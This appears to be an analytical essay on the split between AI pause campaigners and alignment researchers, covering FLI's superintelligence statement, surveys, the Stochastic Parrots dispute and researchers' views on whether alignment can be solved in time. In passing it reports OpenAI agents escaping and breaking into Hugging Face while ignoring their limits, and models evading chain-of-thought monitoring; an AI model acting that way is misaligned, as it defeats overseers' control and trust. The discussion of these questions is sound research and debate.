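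An informal poll of effective altruists suggests that such intermediate views are common, though it is hard to conclude much from its 39 answers. Of those who answered, 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, and 5 per cent wanted to speed up development in a safe American lab. Another 21 per cent wanted a pause only after a particular event or threshold, and 31 per cent preferred some other regulation. These last two groups make up about half the answers, and neither fits easily into a camp. A critic replied that no big funders or leaders of major organisations had answered, and that they mattered more than the average respondent.

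Another commenter, Raemon, worried that the essay would make the division worse, because asking people which side they were on encouraged them to see themselves as members of a group. Raemon also objected that the scheme ignored the difference between never building superintelligence and waiting until it was safe. Someone replied that this difference does not matter yet, because both groups would recommend the same thing today. The point about group membership is harder to answer. One reader drew a comparison with climate change in the United States, where he thought doubt had grown along with the evidence because the subject had become a matter of political identity.

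Others welcomed the division. One said the statement broke up an alliance that had lumped together people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who do not. He did not consider Camp A immoral, but thought it necessary to be blunt about which course would kill everyone.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply by a former alignment researcher who had moved towards campaigning, proposed a different way of dividing people. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race cannot be stopped. The plans are compatible, so a researcher could think Plan 1 has little chance of success, work full time on Plan 2, and still say publicly that Plan 1 would be good.

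The reply then suggests conformity as one reason so few of them say it. Some people work on Plan 2 because they sincerely think it is the best they can do, while others want status and have talked themselves into believing that their company must get there first. The two groups work together and become friends, which makes the sincere ones reluctant to support Plan 1 too. Asking which side they are on could push them still closer to their colleagues. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate, since a sincere person and a self-deceived one would give the same reasons. A commenter who had talked to several such people thought that most of them found the arguments for extreme danger less convincing than he did.

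The OpenAI employee also thought the statement was too vague to be the basis of a law, because superintelligence has no agreed definition and there is no clear way to separate work on it from work on AI in general. A company improving a coding assistant might be building superintelligence by accident, or a regulator might treat it as though it were. He expected a prohibition to drive development into secret projects, which he considered terrible for safety.

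Tegmark answered that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, pointed out that rules on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He also argued that any working version of the ban would need a global organisation with almost unchecked power, and that nobody would enjoy signing a text with that in it. Mowshowitz replied that nobody would enjoy signing a call to build superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible either, and that there must be other choices. Both Tegmark and Ball have a point. People can reasonably agree on a goal before they have a plan, but some of them will drop out when they see the plan, and nobody can tell from the signatures who they will be.

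Ball surprised people by adding that he would have stayed silent if the statement had just said nobody should ever build superintelligence. The safety condition bothered him because he did not understand how existing research could continue under it. Kokotajlo had assumed that FLI added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

The other condition, strong public buy-in, also lost FLI support. One commenter had signed the extinction statement and would happily have signed the 2025 text if it had stopped at scientific consensus. But after decades in California, where voters often decide laws by referendum, he was sceptical of settling a critical question by a poll or a vote, and gave Brexit as another example. He didn't see the number of people who agreed as a reason to think they were right, and argued that free speech, immigration and free markets have survived partly because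 elites defended them against popular opinion. He accepted that the statement doesn't require a vote. FLI's wish to include the public is understandable, since it had polling in which 64 per cent of people agreed with its position and only 5 per cent supported the status quo.

### The researchers who agreed with a ban but would not sign for one

Also in 2025, before FLI released its statement, a few campaigners privately circulated a one-sentence call to ban superintelligence. They sought signatures from people who had done technical research on alignment or AI extinction risk, mostly outside the frontier companies. They thought the public and politicians would be astonished to learn how many experts wanted a ban, and that a single sentence signed by perhaps 100 to 300 of them would make this easy to explain. Some researchers agreed with the sentence but declined to sign it, and the campaigners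 published a list of their reasons.

Several of the reasons for not signing concerned the wording. Some researchers found a term ambiguous, wanted more precision, or wanted the sentence to mention the issue they cared about most. Some who already spoke publicly about the danger saw no need to sign a cruder summary of their views. The campaigners replied that everyone has a favourite wording that hardly anyone else would sign. They compared the sentence to "the sky is blue", which is not strictly true but is worth saying if powerful people insist that the sky is green. They accepted, however, that people had a good reason not to sign if they thought the sentence misrepresented their views.

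Some researchers also had policy objections: they did not want a permanent ban, or wanted to know how it would end. The campaigners replied that their sentence did not mention permanence and that any ban can be lifted if scientists and the public change their minds. They wanted a ban about as hard to reverse as those on human cloning or on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But they conceded that a ban might outlast the reasons for it, so the objection has some merit. A researcher who hopes that aligned superintelligence will cure diseases has to consider the harm done by a ban that lasts thirty years too long.

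Another worry was that governments would never agree to give up something as valuable as superintelligence. The campaigners pointed out that governments had passed up human cloning, even though a country could in theory have raised a million copies of a brilliant scientist. Cloning is a weak comparison because its benefits would take decades to arrive, while AI companies are already making money.

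Some researchers were happy to describe the danger but believed that recommending a law was a different activity and needed more thought. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since it keeps the scientist's job separate from the politician's. It may also be modesty, because researchers can know how a model could go wrong without knowing how to write a treaty. The campaigners replied that politicians need a clear signal from experts before they will make difficult decisions, and that silence is not neutral.

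Other people refused because they did not want to put themselves forward or did not feel expert enough. The campaigners offered the first group the same kind of arrangement as Tegmark, a promise to sign only if enough others did. They told the second group that the list could state each person's actual role and leave readers to judge. Some researchers also feared for the reputation of the whole field. They thought the safety community had limited political capital and should save it for after a catastrophe, when governments would be ready to act. The campaigners thought governments would respond well to a catastrophe only if somebody had prepared the argument beforehand.

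Most of the researchers approached did not work for a frontier company, and those who gave these reasons for refusing already agreed that a ban would be good. The usual explanations, pressure from an employer and optimism about alignment, therefore can't be the main reason they held back. However, the campaigners did not report how many people gave each reason, and "I would have worded it differently" can be a polite way to decline. Asking these people to write a sentence they would sign could help show whether wording was the real objection. Someone unhappy only with the wording should be able to write one, but someone afraid of the publicity probably would not.

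A reader of the list made nearly the same suggestion for a different reason. He thought the campaigners had worked backwards by writing a sentence and then asking researchers to accept it. Researchers care whether each word is literally true, while campaigners care what the public will remember, so he advised asking the most important researchers what they would be willing to say, then revising the text until they had no major objections. He believed the Center for AI Safety had drafted its extinction statement this way. The July 2026 letter on pacing, from employees of frontier companies, was also easy for doubters to sign because it did not require them to believe the time to slow down had come, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

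## How do academic researchers fit in, and who cites whom?

Campaigners rely on professors for much of their authority. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announced FLI's superintelligence statement and listed Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton ahead of the broadcasters, politicians and actors who had signed.

Disagreements among professors who fear superintelligence suggest that employers alone don't decide which side people take, since most professors draw no salary from a frontier company. Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and David Krueger all fear superintelligence and want governments to restrict AI, but they favour different restrictions and spend their time on different things.

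### Four professors who want limits on AI

Bengio signed both FLI letters and also does alignment research. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build advanced AI that people can trust. Its main project, Scientist AI, would model the world and answer questions honestly, including about how uncertain its answers are. The governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

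This research has made Yoshua Bengio more hopeful. In January 2026 he said it had changed his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Yet by September he was warning that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and he wanted treaties and guardrails like those for nuclear weapons. He may well believe both, because a safe design does little good if companies are in too much of a hurry to use it. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* compares AI development to driving into unknown territory with his children and grandchild in the car, while competition pushes everyone to accelerate.

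In his October 2026 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded employees of those companies to resign. He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and admitted that he had once played down the danger because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. A company researcher could reply that Bengio, unlike most people, has a great deal of public money to do safety research elsewhere.

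Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio. He was still at Google when FLI published the pause letter in March 2023 and did not sign it. He left later that year and signed the superintelligence statement in 2025. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he joined the calls to slow AI down and said that the risk of losing control is significant but that experts are guessing at the odds. A month later, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he joined 400 scientists in asking for a global body to contain AI.

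He does not expect AI development to stop, though. In an interview that October, he said AI was too useful in science and medicine, and too profitable, for that to happen. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he instead wants developers to be required to convince independent assessors that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with new medicines. Hinton thought governments might have only a year or two to prepare.

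These views are compatible with the statement he signed, because it would ban only superintelligence. They are further from PauseAI's proposal, which restricts training rather than release. The difference matters if a model can do harm before its release. Bengio and Charlotte Stix warned in *Time* about AI that companies use internally, and the agents that escaped in 2026 escaped from inside OpenAI. A rule requiring approval before release would not have covered such agents unless it also applied to internal use.

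Hinton also shared the stage with Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where both warned that time to make AI safe was running out (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*).

Russell has the most consistent record of the four. He signed both FLI letters, endorses ControlAI's campaign for a worldwide prohibition, and gave his summary of expert opinion on extinction to PauseAI, a group that organises street demonstrations.

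Krueger has gone furthest into campaigning. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012, then went to Montreal to study under Bengio. He was already worried about extinction and hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about it. For most of his time in the field, he said, the subject was taboo and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

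Krueger later helped set up the British government's AI safety institute. Since leaving, he has called many of its methods "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. He wants enforceable international limits on what AI can do, and thinks the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. When company leaders proposed a slowdown in September 2026, he told Vennavally-Rao that slowing down would not be enough (*Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, 2026).

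Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable, tries to persuade the public that AI is a political choice. He asked for $1.5 million on the crowdfunding site Manifund, and a month before the appeal closed the page showed $5,182. According to the page, he also hoped for grants from FLI and other funders, and private donors had tentatively promised $40,000. LawZero has far more funding, partly because building AI costs much more than talking about it. A crowdfunding page also shows only part of a group's income. Still, the difference fits the idea that worried academics find it easier to get money for research than for campaigning.

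Bengio and Krueger are the most informative pair to compare. Bengio taught Krueger, both are professors at the University of Montreal, and neither works for a frontier company, so their employers and personal ties don't explain why Bengio mainly works on building safer AI while Krueger mainly campaigns against AI development. More likely, they disagree about how much technical work can achieve while the AI race continues.

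Bengio tells people to leave certain employers, Krueger dismisses some safety testing, and Hinton doubts that AI can be stopped. None of the three disavows a campaign group in these statements, and someone could hold any of these views and still work with PauseAI.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

Other academics opposed the 2023 pause letter because they thought FLI was worried about the wrong thing. Some of them were especially annoyed that the letter cited their own research in its footnotes.

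The letter's opening sentence said extensive research had shown that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. The letter cited 12 pieces of research. One was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without understanding them. They warned that companies were rushing to build ever larger models despite the models' energy use and the bias in their training data. The paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, who co-led its work on AI ethics (Fortune, 2023).

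FLI may have thought the paper an obvious one to cite because its authors had also warned against a race to build larger models. But they had warned that people would overestimate these models, and FLI cited them to support a claim about AI that rivals human intelligence. Bender said the letter fed the hype around AI. Gebru complained that FLI had misinterpreted the paper, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*.

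On 31 March 2023, the four authors replied jointly in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded. They said that the harms from "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations who deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including one they had proposed themselves, which was to mark synthetic media so that people can tell it from the real thing. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, a phrase Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They were not surprised that FLI had written the letter, because they associated FLI with longtermism, the view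 that influencing the distant future is a moral priority, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

Tegmark answered the critics in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This is a reasonable rule, but FLI's citation of *Stochastic Parrots* breaks it. The sentence was about AI with human-competitive intelligence, and *Stochastic Parrots* argues against viewing language models that way.

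Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom FLI cited, had a different complaint. She had argued that existing AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war, so she accepted that AI could contribute to existential dangers but said it did not need human-level intelligence to do so. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought FLI had repeatedly focused on speculative future versions of problems that were already hurting people. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI also cited, defended the letter and said it was sensible to prepare for unlikely disasters. Reuters reported the views of researchers behind only three of the 12 cited works, which is little evidence of what the rest thought.

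In Benford's terms this was mainly a diagnostic dispute, since the two sides could agree about labelling synthetic media and still disagree about what was wrong. Both sides also had institutional interests. Mitchell said that FLI's account of AI benefited its supporters, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. But Mitchell worked for an AI company, Hugging Face, and neither affiliation settles who was right. The critics' best argument was that politicians have limited time, and that spending it on hypothetical superintelligence leaves less for biased software. That depends on whether interest in one danger reduces interest in the other, which neither side had shown.

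### How separate are safety and ethics research?

Two groups of researchers have since tried to measure how little the safety and ethics fields have to do with each other.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

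Roytburg and Miller then connected every pair of researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. In this network, 83.1 per cent of the ties were between researchers in the same field. Chains of at most five co-authorship ties connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random, so the separation is greater than chance would produce.

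The separation between safety and ethics research is probably less complete than the 83 per cent figure suggests. That figure is higher than the within-field rate for safety researchers (73.5 per cent) or ethics researchers (68.2 per cent), perhaps because it leaves out ties to people who work on both. In the network, 51 per cent of authors had matched keywords from both fields. Matching a keyword is an easy test to pass, but this much overlap among regular authors makes it hard to describe the fields as separate.

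Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of this dependence therefore seems to reflect a general pattern in co-authorship, where a few people write with a great many others, rather than a divide between the fields.

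For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from peer-reviewed venues, research groups and individual researchers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored each paper it could read in full on how seriously its authors engage with the other field's arguments and how far they combine the concerns of both fields. The two scores divide the papers into four groups.

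| How authors treat the other field | Engage with its arguments? | Combine both fields' concerns? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |

Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other field. Ethics researchers do this more often than safety researchers, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. In compartmentalised coexistence, people share a conference or divide up the work, with one side taking fairness and the other alignment, but don't discuss their disagreements. Critical bridging means working on a common problem while openly discussing those disagreements. For example, a researcher might take a safety method that trains models on human preferences and use it to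 study whose preferences a model should follow.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring system counts any paper that says little about those tensions. A paper on how image classifiers handle noisy pictures may have no reason to mention labour exploitation. A more informative finding is that 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never refer to the other field, though many of these may also be on narrow technical subjects.

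The scoring was also difficult. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where the reasons convinced them. The exact sizes of the three small groups are therefore uncertain, although disengagement would almost certainly remain by far the largest group.

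The question of how to give AI the right values produces the most cooperation between the two fields and also much of the conflict. Moral reasoning is discussed in about a third of the papers that confront the other field and about a third of those that try to work with it, compared with a tenth of the papers that don't engage with it.

Some of the distance comes from how researchers work. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI*. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less, and collaborated less with other disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the fields together, so researchers in general may be further apart than those in this sample.

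Social ties may matter too. Bo and colleagues cite critics, including Ahmed and colleagues (2023), who think the AI safety community's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism (a movement for clearer reasoning, centred on the forum LessWrong) have made it ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. Many pause advocates come from the same circles, so an ethics researcher may see a dispute between Yudkowsky and an alignment researcher at Anthropic as an argument within one group.

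The two fields do cooperate on some large projects. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a review of the evidence on AI risks for policymakers. Its authors included Hinton and Russell, but also Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report largely neglects bias and fairness. Bengio shares some of the ethics researchers' concerns. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he thinks too little attention goes to how AI could help create monopolies or keep politicians in power.

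### Where pause advocates appear in this research

These studies are about the distance between safety and ethics, not between pause advocates and alignment researchers, whom they would mostly put on the same side. Roytburg and Miller trace the safety field partly to Yudkowsky, who wants advanced AI development stopped, and partly to a 2016 research agenda whose authors include Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic.

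They also cite broad support for the 2023 pause as evidence that safety and ethics researchers agree about unrestrained AI development. This is hard to reconcile with the DAIR statement, whose authors include some of the best-known people in AI ethics. Some ethics researchers did want companies to slow down, but they did not necessarily support FLI.

Measuring the pause divide would require counting how often campaigners and alignment researchers cite each other, and for what. The few examples here are only a small check. Roytburg and Miller cite Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the argument that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable. Bo and colleagues cite an older work by Yudkowsky as one of the origins of concern about existential risk. Both papers use Yudkowsky, a leading campaigner, as a source of ideas about the danger and leave aside his proposed remedy.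 By contrast, a footnote by the Existential Risk Observatory cites the campaign group PauseAI for its policy proposal.

Campaigners' proposals do reach academic audiences. The proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI include MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Publication is not endorsement, but it brings a campaign group's proposal to both alignment and ethics researchers. Scher and colleagues begin by saying that "many experts" think premature superintelligence could be catastrophic. Bengio and Hinton share this opinion, but holding it does not require accepting the treaty.

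## Do the two sides disagree about whether alignment can be solved in time?

The simplest reason for someone who shares Bengio's and Hinton's fears to oppose a treaty would be that they expect researchers to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. After a 2023 debate about pausing AI, one participant thought that most of the disagreement was about whether this would happen. He found that people who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and that they differed from its supporters more in their predictions than in their values. If he was right, someone's view of the technical problem should be enough to predict which side they take.

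Whether alignment can be solved in time depends on how much work it requires and how long researchers have, and people can be pessimistic about either.

### How hard researchers think alignment is

Yudkowsky and Soares are near the pessimistic end. They helped write MIRI's introduction to the danger, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They expect a superintelligence to pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. They also expect little warning. In the board game Go, computers went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. If general AI improves that abruptly, researchers will have little time to study systems that are strong enough to fail in the important ways but still weak enough to correct. Their method will then have to work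 the first time, on a system much more capable than any they tested it on.

This claim is about current methods, so better ones might still work. A few people think alignment is impossible however long researchers spend on it. The best known is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot fully predict a system smarter than themselves and so can never guarantee that it is safe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites his estimate of a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. On this view, a temporary pause makes little sense because there would never be a good time to end it. But the argument may be too strong, since someone playing against a good chess program can be confident that it will try to win without being able to predict its moves. It is hard for alignment researchers to get the same confidence about a system whose goal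 nobody wrote down.

Other researchers think alignment is solvable, but not at the speed companies are going. In December 2025 Stuart Russell said that safe AI was possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors, and would not do so without regulation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his view and that of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent with international coordination between governments and serious investment in safety. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander's first choice is a global pause lasting decades, during which researchers could work on alignment or on making people more intelligent.

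The most optimistic researchers expect ordinary trial and error to be enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

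One reason for this optimism is how language models turned out. In 2019 Bengio, Russell and others were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values, because the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated environments. Developers now start by training models on enormous amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso thinks the models get a fairly good understanding of human values from it. Progress has also been gradual. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says this lets developers improve their safeguards along with their models. They can also use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger, untrusted ones.

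Transformer collected these views before OpenAI's agents escaped in mid-2026, and even then the optimists had reservations. Leike said researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Greenblatt expected many methods to break down once models were far more capable than people.

Garriga-Alonso and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how fast the final stage of AI development will go. Garriga-Alonso thinks people can survive many failures, because powerful models are expensive and improve smoothly, so no new model will suddenly overpower everyone else. That would be harder to count on if AI systems did most AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of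 AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. It therefore seems unlikely that company researchers oppose a pause because they expect to have plenty of time.

### What company researchers said in September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the state of alignment, on 6 September 2026. He says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026).

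He describes two main ways of training a model to behave well. One is to reward it for actions that fit a set of written principles, which works in most cases but may fail in situations unlike those in training. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, for instance, did not try to trick people into giving them access, but they ignored other limits. The other way is to choose training text that encourages good character. But if developers then train the model hard on very difficult tasks, it may learn to bend its principles to justify whatever gets the task done.

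Because neither method is reliable, OpenAI also reads its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It tries not to reward or punish this text, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less dependable because newer models can do more without writing anything out and are better at manipulating their own reasoning.

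A campaigner who quotes only Pachocki's sentence about unsolved alignment leaves out that he was not calling for a halt and intends to keep building. He wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and work on alignment with it, and he hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. He considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

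Two days later Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Earlier in the year Hubinger had praised experiments on deliberately misaligned models as a good way to test and improve methods. These views are compatible, because a method may work well on today's models without being a plan for systems smarter than the people overseeing them.

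Some well-known researchers gave similar or stronger warnings that autumn. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Dario Amodei, who sounds more confident than Hubinger, wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

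MIRI, Pachocki and Hubinger agree that nobody yet has a reliable way to align a superintelligence, but they disagree about whether researchers can find one while companies keep building more capable models.

### Does alignment research need stronger models?

One argument for continuing AI development is that alignment researchers need better models to study. Pachocki points out that progress on safety has depended on progress in AI generally. For example, OpenAI could not monitor a model's chain of thought until it had built models that reason in writing. The 2019 debate about human values may be an even better example, because if the world had stopped training more capable systems that year, researchers might have spent the whole pause on game-playing programs and would not have learned how much a model can pick up from text. A critic of pausing argued in the 2023 debate that theorists who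 wrote about alignment before there were interesting systems to test had led the field into dead ends.

This argument supports delaying a pause as much as rejecting one. Some people want to pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers could learn the most from the available models, but it is hard to know when that is.

Pause advocates reply that researchers already have more to study in existing models than they can handle. Pachocki's essay gives them some support. He says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from training to new situations, and that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them. Attendees at a February 2026 summit on existential risk also broadly agreed that AI safety had a greater shortage of talent than of money. If there are too few researchers to understand existing models, a stronger model adds to the backlog.

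Each side seems right about some problems. Researchers don't need a stronger model to study why current agents ignore limits on their actions. But developers can't learn whether their tests would catch skilful deception by testing a model too weak to deceive them, and a model strong enough for that test might also be strong enough to escape.

Stronger models could also ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of the research. Pachocki is counting on this, and doubts that people will develop a theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI. Some attendees at the February summit wondered whether this was a strategy or just building superintelligence and hoping for the best. People would have to check alignment research done by a system they did not yet trust.

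How much a slowdown helps depends on how much safer researchers can make AI in each extra month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats loss of control as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened already. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent, probability of losing control. If companies take two years to make the same progress and the monthly hazard stays the same, the total doubles to 0.24 and the probability rises to about 21 per cent, because people are exposed to dangerous systems for longer. The slowdown reduces the risk only if the extra research cuts the average monthly hazard by more than half.

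Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, though Amodei argues that today's models have made it far more productive than a few years ago. A pause advocate could answer that a halt differs from a slowdown. If governments stopped development while AI was still fairly safe, the monthly hazard would stay low throughout, and researchers could use the time even if they worked slowly.

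### Are pessimists more likely to want a pause?

Only surveys that cover both alignment and slowing down AI with the same people can answer this question, and there are few of them. At the February 2026 summit, the organisers asked leaders in AI safety and related fields for the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent, with a range of 5 to 95 per cent. The question covered any cause, not only AI, and the survey had no question about a pause.

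The organisers did ask which fields most needed significantly more resources, and let respondents choose up to three. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy came near the top. The respondents seem to think politics is more neglected than research, but many may have had policies other than a pause in mind. A critic also complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook.

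Field asked 111 AI experts when people should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The answers were "as fast as possible" for 23 per cent, "soon" for 28 per cent, "eventually, but not soon" for 42 per cent and "never" for 7 per cent. Experts who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale. Those who answered "never" mostly disagreed, averaging 1.8.

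This is what we would expect if people's beliefs about the danger determine which policies they support. But only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them chose "eventually, but not soon". The survey mainly distinguishes experts who take the danger seriously from those who don't. It can't show whether the most pessimistic people are the most eager to stop among those who are already worried.

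The best evidence about alignment researchers themselves is an older survey, from 2024, which Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop describe in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. About 125 alignment researchers filled it in, nearly all after seeing it on LessWrong. They generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and more than 60 per cent agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

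We can't tell from the totals whether the pessimists were the ones who wanted a pause. Suppose that 70 out of 100 researchers are pessimists and 60 support a pause. All 60 supporters could be pessimists, or they could be all 30 optimists and only 30 of the 70 pessimists. Berg and colleagues tried to predict people's answers from their personalities and moral values, and found that support for a pause depended most on how they felt about liberty. That analysis left out people's views on alignment, but the anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check whether pessimists were more likely to support a pause.

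The wording is also a problem, because a dramatic slowdown and a pause are different policies. A survey from late 2026 has the same problem. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Supporters of Pachocki's voluntary slowdowns and of PauseAI's treaty would both count towards that majority.

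### Pessimists who stay, and optimists who would accept a ban

People with similar expectations about AI can reach different conclusions. Coxon and Hubinger both worked at Anthropic and thought AI might kill everyone. Coxon resigned and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, urged other researchers to think twice about what they were doing. Hubinger stayed and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. They disagreed publicly about whether the company was behaving responsibly, not about how hard alignment is.

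Alexander explains why someone who would prefer a global pause might still want worried people to stay at the companies. If governments never agree on a pause, he hopes the companies that take alignment seriously will be ahead of the rest. Just before reaching superintelligence, those companies could stop for as long as their lead lasts and do alignment research, using models almost as capable as the ones they fear. This backup plan requires good alignment teams, so he thinks worried employees who quit damage it while doing very little to bring about a global pause.

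Alexander admits that this plan is dangerous. It also requires a company to race for a lead, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's racing encourages its rivals to race too. No one can be sure that a company would stop when the time came, with less careful competitors a few months behind.

Some pessimists even work on making models more capable. In 2025 an Anthropic employee with such a job called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless, and thought stopping all progress in AI capabilities for a few decades would be a substantial improvement. This person stayed because they wanted Anthropic to have more influence, though they considered the faster progress a downside. They would probably have quit if many people at other companies had felt the same way. The employee would have counted as a supporter of a moratorium in a survey, despite doing the kind of work that pause advocates protest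 against.

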